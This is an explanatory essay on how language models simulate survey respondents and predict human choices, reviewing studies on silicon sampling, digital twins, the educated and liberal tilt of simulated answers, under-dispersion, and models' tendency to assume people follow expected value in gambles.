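# Why language models mispredict what people do without deliberating

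## What does it mean for a language model to predict people?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make predictions about people. Pollsters and market researchers prompt them to guess how voters or shoppers would answer a questionnaire. AI developers use them to simulate human users or to judge what someone would want. Critics often say that the people in these predictions are too educated, reflective and calculating, and that the models therefore mispredict behavior driven by habit, impulse, anger or group loyalty.

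Suppose someone plans on Sunday to cook a healthy dinner on Wednesday and has the vegetables in the fridge, but gets home late and exhausted on Wednesday. A language model asked whether the person will cook might answer yes, because the person cares about health, made a plan and already paid for the food. Those are good reasons, and someone who weighed them might well cook, but many tired people order their usual pizza without weighing anything. A model could also make the opposite mistake and predict takeaway for everyone, since the internet has many jokes about wilting vegetables. Which mistake is more likely depends on how developers built the model and exactly what the user asked for.

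### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives an example: after "Can you come" the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, and changing "come" to "eat" reverses the two. Developers train the model on a very large amount of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that the token that really came next receives a higher probability. A model with only this training is called a base model. Its answer about the tired cook is a guess at how a document would continue, so the answer changes depending on whether the prompt resembles, for example, a wellness blog or a sitcom script.

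Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers first train it further on example conversations. People or other programs then grade its answers, and more training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Base training favours text that resembles what people wrote, whereas post-training favours answers that graders prefer or that a checker marks correct. A balanced, well-informed answer may score well and still be a poor prediction of what an angry or uninformed person would say.

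Step-by-step reasoning is text that a model writes before its answer. A user can ask the model to think the problem through (chain-of-thought prompting), or developers can build this in as a reasoning mode. Either way, the tokens the model writes become part of the text on which its final answer depends. This helps with arithmetic because intermediate results stay available. The benefit is less obvious when predicting what the tired cook will do, because if the model first writes out the considerations for and against cooking, it bases its prediction on a list that the cook never made.

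Researchers can record the answer a model writes, or they can read the probabilities directly. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the usual way of reading the probabilities. The researcher labels the options with letters, takes the model's probabilities for "A", "B" and so on as the next token, and rescales them to sum to one. A single prompt then yields a whole distribution of answers. But when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 census questions to 43 models, all of the models were biased towards whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over shuffled orderings, the base models' answers were close to uniform regardless of the question. Those models are old now, and the prompts described no particular person, but the results show that a model's probabilities for the letters may not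 reflect its probabilities for the opinions they label.

### Silicon sampling and its relatives

Silicon sampling means using a language model, prompted with descriptions of people, to produce survey answers in place of human respondents. The name comes from a 2023 journal paper by Argyle and colleagues, which had been cited more than 1,300 times according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025). They used GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a large academic survey of US voters.

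For each human respondent, the researchers used the person's survey answers to write a short first-person backstory. It covered race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing, whether the person discussed politics with family and friends, and, for 2012 and 2016, state of residence and feelings about the flag. The backstory ended in an unfinished sentence, "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers took the model's probability for each candidate's name, adding up variants such as "Trump" and "TRUMP", and counted a probability above one half for the Republican as a Republican vote. A simulated respondent is a model prompted in this way to answer as one described person.

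Borrowing the backstories from a real survey solves a problem of representation. GPT-3 learned from the internet, and people who write on the internet are a skewed sample of the public. But a vote share is an average over kinds of people:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B)

Here V is the vote, B is a backstory, and the sum runs over all backstories. The researchers took the mix of people, P(B), from the ANES, so the model had to supply only P(V | B), the vote of a given kind of person. The results of Argyle and colleagues were close for a first attempt:

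| Election | Republican vote, GPT-3 (average probability) | Republican vote, ANES respondents | Simulated and real respondent agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included the 2020 result. But the agreement was uneven. For strong partisans it reached 97% in all three years, while for pure independents it was 59%, 62% and 53%, the last barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that independents are the most conflicted and least politically knowledgeable voters, and so the hardest for anyone to predict. That is fair, but the gap also suggests that much of the agreement came from the party label, since a backstory that includes party and ideology already largely reveals how someone voted.

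Later results are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that found good matches for some outcomes and distorted portrayals of groups for others. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that both a quicker and a slower way of running the method on GPT 5.4 produced results that diverged meaningfully from the human samples. Smith's Pew Research Center report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), concludes that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly.

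The Pew surveys used digital twins, which are simulated respondents each built from extensive data about one real person, whereas Argyle and colleagues used about ten facts. Researchers proposed twins partly because simulations based on thin descriptions tend to lack variety, according to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a mega-study of the technique. The standard for success is also higher, because a twin should match the individual and not just their demographic group.

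A user simulator, by contrast, is a model that plays the human user while developers train or test another AI system. It has to keep up a conversation, and to be realistic it should sometimes misread an instruction, lose patience or give up. Developers may have no actual person's behaviour to check it against.

### Saying, doing and wanting

A user who asks a model to predict someone may want to know what the person will say, what the person will do, or what the person would endorse wanting after informed and unhurried thought. Some researchers propose the last of these, called a reflective preference, as the proper goal for an AI that serves people. The three can all differ. The cook might say in a survey on Sunday that they intend to cook on Wednesday, then do something else when Wednesday comes. On reflection, the cook might decide that an early night matters more than vegetables.

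Most of the evidence for silicon sampling concerns the first. The ANES figures above are based on votes that respondents reported to an interviewer. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a method that reproduced how people ranked 57 personal-care product concepts by intention to buy, with about 90% of the consistency people show when they answer the same survey twice. This is strong evidence about stated intentions, but not about what people bought.

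Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, makes the same distinction in politics, arguing that the share of likely voters who would choose a candidate today is a much less real quantity than the count of ballots. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data and ordinary polls with the ballots in 14 Senate races in the 2026 US midterms. The synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, and same-day averages of ordinary polls missed it by 6.4. (Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily.) Verasight sells surveys of people, so it has an interest in the outcome.

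The distinction between what people do and what they say they will do matters for the criticism that models make people too reasonable. A prediction that the cook will cook on Wednesday may be wrong about what the cook does but right about what the cook would tell a pollster on Sunday, because people also overstate how much they deliberate.

### Acting without deliberation

Psychologists have long had terms for the difference between the planned dinner and the pizza. Dual-process theory, which Güss and Powell (2026) rank among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology, distinguishes fast, effortless, intuitive thinking from slow, effortful deliberation. Daniel Kahneman popularized the names System 1 and System 2 for these two kinds of thinking. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* repeats his standard example, in which the answer to 2 + 2 comes to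 mind automatically but 17 × 24 takes work.

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, offer a more careful version. They replace the "System" labels, which Stanovich had introduced, with Type 1 and Type 2 processing, because the old labels suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems. Type 1 processing runs on its own and does not need working memory, the small store in which people hold information while using it. Type 2 processing does need working memory, and it lets a person think through a hypothetical situation without confusing it with the real one. Type 1 processing is often fast, unconscious and prone to error, but Evans and Stanovich do not make these features part of its definition. On their account, Type 1 supplies a default response, and Type 2 may or may not intervene. The tired cook's default is pizza, and Type 2 does not intervene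 to change it.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) think even this is too neat. In *The Insidious Number Two*, they argue that nobody has shown that awareness, efficiency, intention and control go together in two bundles, that there are good reasons to think they do not, and that each of the four notions is itself incoherent. They conclude that psychologists should abandon the typology. One of their examples is a skilled typist, who hits the keys without conscious monitoring but always means to start typing. Another is the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Almost everyone cannot help first thinking that the ball costs 10 cents (it costs 5), but the thought comes only to people who are trying to solve the puzzle.

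Evans, Stanovich and other defenders of dual-process theory replied that the theory needs only one defining feature, not a set of features that occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a feature that correlates with nothing else can't be used to predict anything, and they quoted passages from the defenders' own papers that still group the old features together.

Wim De Neys, who signed that defence, later challenged the assumption that some answers are available only through deliberation, in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023). In the experiments he reviews, participants give a first answer under time pressure, often while memorising something else, and then answer again without these constraints. Those whose final answer is correct were usually correct the first time. In a large study he cites by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, restricting deliberation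 across many classic reasoning problems lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%. De Neys adds that the theory gives no threshold, in seconds or in mental load, at which intuition stops and deliberation starts. *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* holds that no good evidence currently settles whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or in degree.

These objections seriously weaken the two-system picture, but people still often act without first considering whether to, and a definition needs only that observation here. Behaviour is non-deliberative when the person does not weigh reasons before acting. This includes habit, impulse, emotional reaction and unreflective group loyalty. The definition does not depend on brain systems, speed or consciousness, and it allows for degrees, since the cook may have hesitated for a second at the fridge door. Non-deliberative behaviour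 is also not necessarily mistaken. De Neys's evidence shows that people often reach the correct answer without deliberating, so a model's prediction of a correct answer does not necessarily rest on the assumption that the person deliberated.

### Four claims to test

The criticism of language models runs several ideas together, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Models speak for the educated. Their answers on behalf of a whole population resemble the answers of its better-schooled members. Survey data broken down by education can test this.
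2. Models expect too much calculation. They predict that people choose more correctly, knowledgeably or consistently than they do, an error that goes by the name of hyper-rationality. The natural tests are gambles, games and quizzes, where a best or correct answer exists.
3. Models miss impulse and habit. Testing this takes records of what people did, because a questionnaire captures only what they report.
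4. Models miss group loyalty. Here the comparison is between real and simulated members of a group, such as a political party.

A model could easily fit one of these descriptions and not another. It might write in the voice of a graduate and still overstate how much partisans despise each other. There are early reasons to doubt the fourth claim in particular. Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-3 list four words to describe each party's supporters. Answering as one very liberal Democrat, it described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic. Human judges thought a person had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the lists people actually wrote. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

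### Matching the average and missing everyone

All four claims depend on what counts as a match. Suppose 100 people rate a proposal from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly for). Fifty answer 1 and fifty answer 7, so the average is 4. If all 100 simulated respondents answer 4, the simulated average matches the real one exactly, but no real person gave that answer and every prediction is off by 3 points. The standard deviation is 3 among the people and 0 among the simulated respondents. Researchers call this lack of variety under-dispersion.

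A different simulation might assign fifty 1s and fifty 7s at random. It would get both the average and the spread right, so its group-level accuracy would be excellent. Its individual-level accuracy would still be poor. Half of its predictions would be exactly right and half would be off by 6, so the average error would again be 3 points.

Simulated respondents can come close to a survey total even when their traits are combined unrealistically. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) created respondents by drawing each trait separately from the ANES totals, so a strong Republican could easily come out as extremely liberal. Biden's simulated share in 2020 was between 56.6% and 58.0% over ten runs, compared with 58.9% among the real respondents. Backstories copied from real individuals gave 55.6%, which was further from the real share. *Synthetic replacements for human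 survey data* likewise found that ChatGPT's opinions were remarkably similar to those of ANES respondents at the coarsest level, but that the underlying distribution had problems.

Language models look less impressive when their predictions are tested person by person. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models a Taiwanese voter's demographic details and answers to 28 survey questions, and had them predict the same voter's answers to 14 others. The best model was exactly right 52% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common answer. Its predictions also varied less than the real answers, with 84% of their standard deviation on average. When the question was whether a strong leader who ignores parliament would be good for the country, all three models' predictions had less than half the spread of the real answers.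 A conventional statistical model that Ku and colleagues trained on the same survey averaged only 72% of the real standard deviation, because any predictor with limited information about a person does better by staying near the middle.

Under-dispersion can also be mistaken for overestimating how reasonable people are. In the example of the 100 people, the simulated public looks moderate and thoughtful, but a model could produce the same row of 4s merely by underestimating how much people's answers vary.

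## Whose answers do simulated survey respondents give?

People with more education have not necessarily thought more about their answers. A graduate may answer a question about benefit fraud in two seconds out of party loyalty, while someone who left school at sixteen and lives next door to a claimant may have thought about it for years. Researchers have mostly studied education, and the evidence about reflection is thinner and indirect.

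### The tilt towards educated opinion

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the options with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. In the main test, the prompt didn't describe a particular person, so the result shows whose answers a model gives by default.

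Their measure takes account of how far apart two answers are. If everyone in a group says "a great deal", then "a fair amount" is a smaller miss than "not at all". The researchers numbered the options in order and computed the Wasserstein distance (WD), which is the least amount of probability-shifting that turns one distribution into the other, with longer shifts costing more. For a question with N options the largest possible distance is N − 1, so they defined alignment as

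A = average over all questions of [1 − WD / (N − 1)]

A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table gives some of the scores for davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model post-trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
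| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The base models' answers were closest to those of people with low incomes and moderate views, while the answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. Much of the talk about models sounding like graduates comes from this result. But the gap between rich and poor in the second column is only 0.016, and text-davinci-003 is further than davinci from all four groups. One reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, it almost always chose answers approving of Joe Biden, whereas real Democrats disagree with each other. Each of the 60 groups resembled the general public more than any model did.

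Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the tilt may come from the workers who rated the models' answers. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, these workers were mostly young people with degrees. Almost none were over 65, a group that all the models matched poorly. OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. The tilt varied by topic, and even the generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion. When the researchers told the models to answer as a member of a particular group, most models moved closer to that group, but by a similar amount for every group, so they still matched some groups better than others.

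Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found the option A bias described earlier, think much of this pattern is an artefact. They repeated the analysis on the same Pew polls and found that a model's alignment with a group mostly depends on how evenly the group's answers are spread across the options. Within their demographic categories, people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics happen to have the most evenly spread answers, while people over 65 and the widowed have the least evenly spread. A model that answered at random would therefore seem to represent moderates and people with low incomes better than it represents the elderly.

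That explanation is convincing for the base models' results, but less so for a model like text-davinci-003, whose answers were far from random. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say only that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could be an artefact, and Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held up when they shuffled the options. More recently, Pew Research Center has summarized many studies, including its own, as showing that AI estimates are less accurate for Republican views than for Democratic ones. So the political tilt has persisted beyond the models in which researchers first measured it, while the evidence for a tilt by education is weaker.

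Describing a person in the prompt does not reliably make a model's survey answers match real ones better. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two chat models on more than 70,000 answers from the US part of the World Values Survey. Adding several personal attributes did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse. Results for most questions hardly changed, and the largest distortions affected a few questions and underrepresented groups.

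### Digital twins with 500 answers each

A few demographic facts may be too little to predict a person's answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the mega-study of digital twins, tested much richer descriptions. A panel of about 2,000 Americans had spent an average of 145 minutes answering more than 500 questions. These covered their background, personality, economic preferences and purchases, and included cognitive tests and classic experiments on bias. To create each twin, the researchers put one person's complete answers, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on topics such as privacy, hiring algorithms, luxury goods and political news, and gave the twins the same questions. In all, 1,784 people took part. The team registered the 164 outcomes and the main performance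 measures in advance, but its analysis of why the twins went wrong was exploratory.

Accuracy here means 1 minus the average error, measured as a share of the answer scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than other people had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

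| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that could easily be chance. They improved the correlation more. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen, using the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4. If their twins' answers are 3 and 3, each is off by one point. The same is true if the answers are 3 and 5, but then the two people are in the right order.

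An earlier study by Park and colleagues, which built twins from two-hour interviews, seemed much more encouraging. Its twins predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. It also reported a much higher correlation than Peng and colleagues found, but calculated it across the questions that one person answered. A twin can do well on that measure just by agreeing with statements that nearly everyone agrees with. Peng and colleagues calculated their correlation across people for each question, which is what a researcher needs to find out who is more likely to buy a product. They also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation in any version was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its random variation set to zero.

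The twins fall short partly because people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, on some participants' real answers to each new question and used it to predict the others' answers. Even when it was trained on 650 people, with the same 500 answers about each of them, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins' correlation of 0.197, reached without any real answers to the new questions, matched that of XGBoost trained on about 180 people.

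The twins' answers also varied less than the human answers, with a smaller standard deviation in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Changing the prompt to match individuals better can worsen the match to the population's spread, according to *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026).

Peng and colleagues also conclude that the twins relied on demographic stereotypes. On average, the full twins' answers differed by 0.132 of the answer scale from those of twins given only demographic facts, by 0.175 from those of a model given no personal information, and by 0.252 from the real people's. These distances are weak evidence on their own, because one model tends to give similar answers to overlapping prompts. The nearly identical accuracy scores are better evidence. Still, XGBoost also gained little accuracy from the extra answers, so they may not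 have contained much useful information for the model to miss.

Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The result for moderates may be another effect of under-dispersion, since a model whose answers stay near the middle of the scale will be closest to the people who answer there. The result for education is consistent with models answering like educated people, but it does not establish this. The twins of people without degrees could be wrong in any direction, not just toward the answers a graduate would give.

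In *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models simulated musical tastes less accurately for people with more education and more income. The study used three models to produce 60 simulated counterparts for each of 9,249 Americans in a 2012 arts survey, and compared the real and simulated answers about 17 genres. All the personal traits together explained only 6% of the variation in error. The larger problem was that simulated respondents liked too many genres. Real respondents liked 24% of the genres on average, while simulated respondents liked 40% to 46%, depending on which company made the model. About 82% of the respondents simulated with GPT-4.1 liked folk music, compared with 19% of real respondents.

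Ma and colleagues also found an old class stereotype in the simulated answers. Income made almost no difference to whether real people liked classical music or jazz, but simulated people with high incomes were clearly more likely to like both. This may partly explain why the models did worse on the rich. It also means a model can get educated people wrong by making them too much like the popular idea of them.

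### Combinations of answers that nobody gives

Random silicon sampling combined people's traits unrealistically, and ordinary simulations can do the same with people's answers. In the arts survey, liking hip-hop was barely linked to liking bluegrass (0.07 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible link), but among the simulated respondents the link was 0.61. For blues and classic rock, the real link was 0.40 and the simulated one was 0.04. Across all 136 pairs of genres, the real and simulated links had nearly the same average strength, but the strength of a pair's real link was almost unrelated to the strength of its simulated one (a correlation of 0.06).

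Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a way to measure this kind of failure for whole people. They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as one point and find the nearest simulated respondent to each real person. They take the 95th percentile of those distances, so that the measure concentrates on the people whom the simulation covers worst but ignores a few extreme cases. Finally, they divide by the same quantity for distances between real people:

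respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(real to simulated) / d₉₅(real to real)

A value of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another sample of real people would. When Kumagae and Kaneko checked the measure with real people instead of simulated ones, they got 1.00.

The researchers tested six models on the US World Values Survey and on the 2024 ANES, always comparing people who shared the same demographic traits. The models' gap ranged from 1.20 to 1.28 on the first survey and from 1.28 to 1.37 on the second. All six did worse in this main test than a program that drew each answer separately from the real totals, with no attempt to make a person's answers fit together, which scored 1.16 and 1.25. The comparison is a little unfair, because the program had the real totals and the models did not. When the researchers corrected the models' totals, the models did slightly better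 than the program, but still worse than a statistical method that also used the real correlations between pairs of questions.

Some models produced respondents who were too typical, so that people with unusual combinations of views had no counterpart. Others, on the ANES, produced combinations unlike those of any real respondent. Letting two of the models reason for longer made their respondents more typical, as did switching to larger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These changes did not always widen the overall gap between simulated and real respondents, and in several cases they narrowed it, but no version matched a sample of real people.

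### Knowing too much and doubting too little

Simulated respondents may have a graduate's opinions, but they have more than a graduate's knowledge. When the new studies by Peng and colleagues included questions with correct answers, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge, unlike the people they represented. They also made more rational choices than those people in several experiments. This happened even though each prompt included the person's answers to 85 questions on cognitive ability, which gave the model plenty of evidence of what the person got wrong.

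Simulated respondents' perfect knowledge is weak evidence that models imitate educated people, since few graduates have perfect knowledge either. More likely, the model's own knowledge gets into answers where it does not belong. De Neys's evidence also showed that people can answer correctly without reflecting.

Real people also often say that they don't know. Santurkar and colleagues found that all the models they tested rarely chose the option of refusing to answer, though refusing is not the same as being unsure. The refusal rate was as low as 1–2% in the post-trained models, even though developers encourage such models not to take sides on contentious issues.

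A survey in Singapore gave respondents a better way to express doubt, the option "hard to say". *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* compares the answers of 2,012 Singaporeans about immigration with those of respondents simulated by GPT-5.4, scoring disagreement as 0, "hard to say" as 1 and agreement as 2. On whether immigration fills important jobs, the people averaged 1.24 and the simulated respondents 2.00, so practically all the simulated respondents agreed. The same happened with the statement that immigration offers people from poor countries a better living. On other questions, such as the effect on unemployment, the simulated average was near 1, which could come from either doubt or an even split between agreement and disagreement. Doubt was therefore clearly missing from the simulated answers to some questions, but not necessarily to all.

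The moral questions in that survey gave a similar result. Respondents rated how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). On seven of the 19 questions, including theft, bribery and benefit fraud, the simulated average was 1.00. The real average for benefit fraud was 2.51, even though most respondents were speaking to an interviewer in their own home and had good reason to sound respectable. These results don't suggest that the simulated respondents weighed the question more carefully, since people can condemn fraud without deliberating, and those who made an exception for it may have been the ones who deliberated.

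### Opinions that fit together too well

The best evidence that simulated people resemble thoughtful ones comes from how well their opinions fit together. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form opinions one issue at a time. Someone may want lower taxes and stricter climate rules and see no conflict. He found ideological consistency mainly among people who follow politics closely.

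Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested whether opinions are as loosely connected in simulated publics as in real ones. They gave three recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys. In every case, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, correlated 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly as they did among people. Party membership also explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. Bang and colleagues say the simulated public behaves like a population of ideologues. The most capable model, GPT-6.1-Sol, had the most extreme results, although the researchers had it answer all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

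If only politically engaged people are this consistent, then the models answer as if everyone were engaged. That gives some support to the claim about reflection, but people can follow politics closely without reflecting on it. A loyal party member, for example, can have perfectly consistent opinions by adopting the party's position on each issue.

*Answering the persona, not the person* suggests that models answer as if they were applying a simple rule to a few facts about the person they are simulating. The study simulated 14,000 Europeans with two models and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with those of the real respondents. It estimated that the real answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions and the simulated answers along about five. There would be only one if every answer followed from a position on a left-right scale. The simulated answers were also more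 typical of people with the same traits. They correlated with those people's average answer at 0.59 and 0.55 for the two models, compared with 0.44 for the real individuals' answers.

Two further findings are evidence against treating consistency across questions as a sign of thought. Bang and colleagues found that two answers drawn for the same simulated person agree less often than a real person's two answers to the same question. We would expect someone who had carefully settled on a view to repeat it. Bang and colleagues also cite work by Shi and Haupt on simulated philosophers, whose answers again correlated too strongly across questions. Philosophers think about such questions for a living, so reflection probably doesn't produce the excess consistency.

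None of these teams ran a direct test, which would ask people for an opinion without warning, give them information and time for discussion, and then ask again. If simulated respondents matched the second set of answers better than the first, that would be evidence that models describe people as more reflective than they are. The test would have to compare people with the same level of education, because otherwise a match with the second set might only mean that discussion moves people towards what graduates already think.

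## Do models expect people to calculate more than they do?

Gambles with stated odds are better than surveys for testing whether simulated respondents think harder than people do, because most survey questions have no correct answer. Anyone with a calculator can work out which gamble pays more on average, and psychologists have spent decades recording how often people choose a different one.

### A sure 3,000 or a chance of 4,000

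The expected value of a gamble is the average amount it would pay someone who played it many times. To find it, multiply each possible payout by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a person can either take 3,000 for sure or accept an 80% chance of winning 4,000 and a 20% chance of winning nothing. The expected value of the gamble is

0.8 × 4,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 3,200

Someone who cared only about the average payoff would gamble, but when the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people this choice in the 1970s, most took the sure 3,000.

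Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory gets this right by changing two parts of the calculation. It assumes that the value people place on money grows more slowly than the amount. On the usual estimate, which Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, also use as their human benchmark, the value of an amount x is x^0.88. That makes 4,000 worth 1.288 times as much as 3,000, instead of 1.333 times. The theory also replaces each probability with a weight for how much it counts in the decision, and an 80% chance gets a weight of only about 0.607. The value of the gamble as a share of the value of the sure sum is then

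0.607 × 1.288 ≈ 0.78

The result is below 1, so the theory predicts that people will take the 3,000. The weight is the main reason. With the true probability of 0.8 in its place, the result would be 1.03, and the gamble would be valued slightly above the 3,000.

A person who plays only once, and who needs the first 3,000 more than the next 1,000, has a good reason to take the sure sum. People's choices are harder to defend in a second example, which *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) quotes from Kahneman and Tversky. People imagine receiving 1,000 and then choose between another 500 for sure and a 50% chance of another 1,000. Most take the 500. They then imagine receiving 2,000 and choose between losing 500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Most now gamble, although both questions offer the same choice between 1,500 for sure and an even chance of 1,000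 or 2,000.

A model may predict that people follow expected value when they have sensible reasons not to, or that they are consistent when they are not. Both errors count as hyper-rationality, but only the second clearly overestimates how rational people are.

### How GPT-4-era models predicted gambles

The main evidence that models expect people to calculate more than they do comes from *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used 9,831 problems from a public collection of choices between two gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem, so the researchers knew what share of answers went to each gamble. They asked five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, to predict what a participant would choose, both directly and after reasoning step by step.

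When GPT-4o reasoned first, it predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97% of the problems. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always choosing that gamble, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. The table shows three of the models. Squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a gamble, so lower is better.

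| Model | Way of answering | Correlation with people | Squared error | Correlation with expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Direct | 0.60 | 0.137 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Reasoning first | 0.64 | 0.160 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 0.48 | 0.199 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning first | 0.61 | 0.164 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-70B | Direct | 0.53 | 0.114 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3-70B | Reasoning first | 0.62 | 0.163 | 0.80 |

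Reasoning made GPT-4-Turbo's predictions correlate slightly better with people's choices but also increased their squared error. Both can happen because correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with people's choices, not how close they are to them. Suppose that in four problems, 70%, 60%, 40% and 30% of people choose the first gamble. A model that predicts 100%, 100%, 0% and 0% picks the more popular gamble every time, and its correlation is 0.95. But its predictions are much too extreme, so its squared error is 0.125. A model that predicts 50% every time has a squared error of only 0.025, even though its predictions don't distinguish between the problems at all.

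When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned first, its predictions were all-or-nothing. In a trial on 1,000 problems, Liu and colleagues got the same answer every time they repeated a question, so they recorded only one answer per problem. For direct answers, they asked GPT-4-Turbo and Llama many times and averaged the results, which gave shares between 0% and 100%. This difference probably explains why error was higher with reasoning. GPT-4o's results support this explanation, because the researchers recorded only one direct answer per problem from it, and its error fell when it reasoned first.

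Under-dispersion therefore explains some of what looks like an assumption that people are rational, but it can't explain why the predictions followed expected value so much more closely than people's choices did.

When the models answered without reasoning first, they weren't especially rational either. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's direct answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model sometimes treated probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them, as if a 1% chance and a 99% chance were the same. People misjudge probabilities, but they rarely ignore them altogether. In a side test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys. It predicted less rational choices than it had for people, and these were closer to what people had actually chosen.

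All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and much more capable ones have replaced them. The results show that asking a model to reason can make it overestimate how much people calculate, but not how large the error is today.

### What newer models choose for themselves

Studies of newer models have mostly tested what the models choose for themselves, which is only indirect evidence of what they expect of people. In Liu and colleagues' experiments the two were similar, since GPT-4o's own choices after reasoning had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value. But the two can differ. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested mostly small models on a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Nox played best of the seven open models, though it was right only 32% of the time. Yet it predicted people's moves in the same game worse than a program that gave every move the same probability.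 The best predictor was Minitaur, whose developers had trained it on records of human experiments.

Newer models mostly follow expected value when a prompt states the odds. Marks and Vollberg offered nine assistant models a choice between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with sums of up to £12. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and three others took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less closely. The older GPT-4o-mini took more than half of the gambles that paid less on average than the sure amount.

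The models differed from people most clearly in how they treated losses. Studies of people typically find that a loss counts for about twice as much as an equal gain, so a person might need a chance of winning £20 to accept an equal chance of losing £10. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, a loss counted for between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as an equal gain, depending on the model. The models were more cautious, and more like people, when the gamble and the sure amount had the same expected value. Most models usually took the sure amount in those cases.

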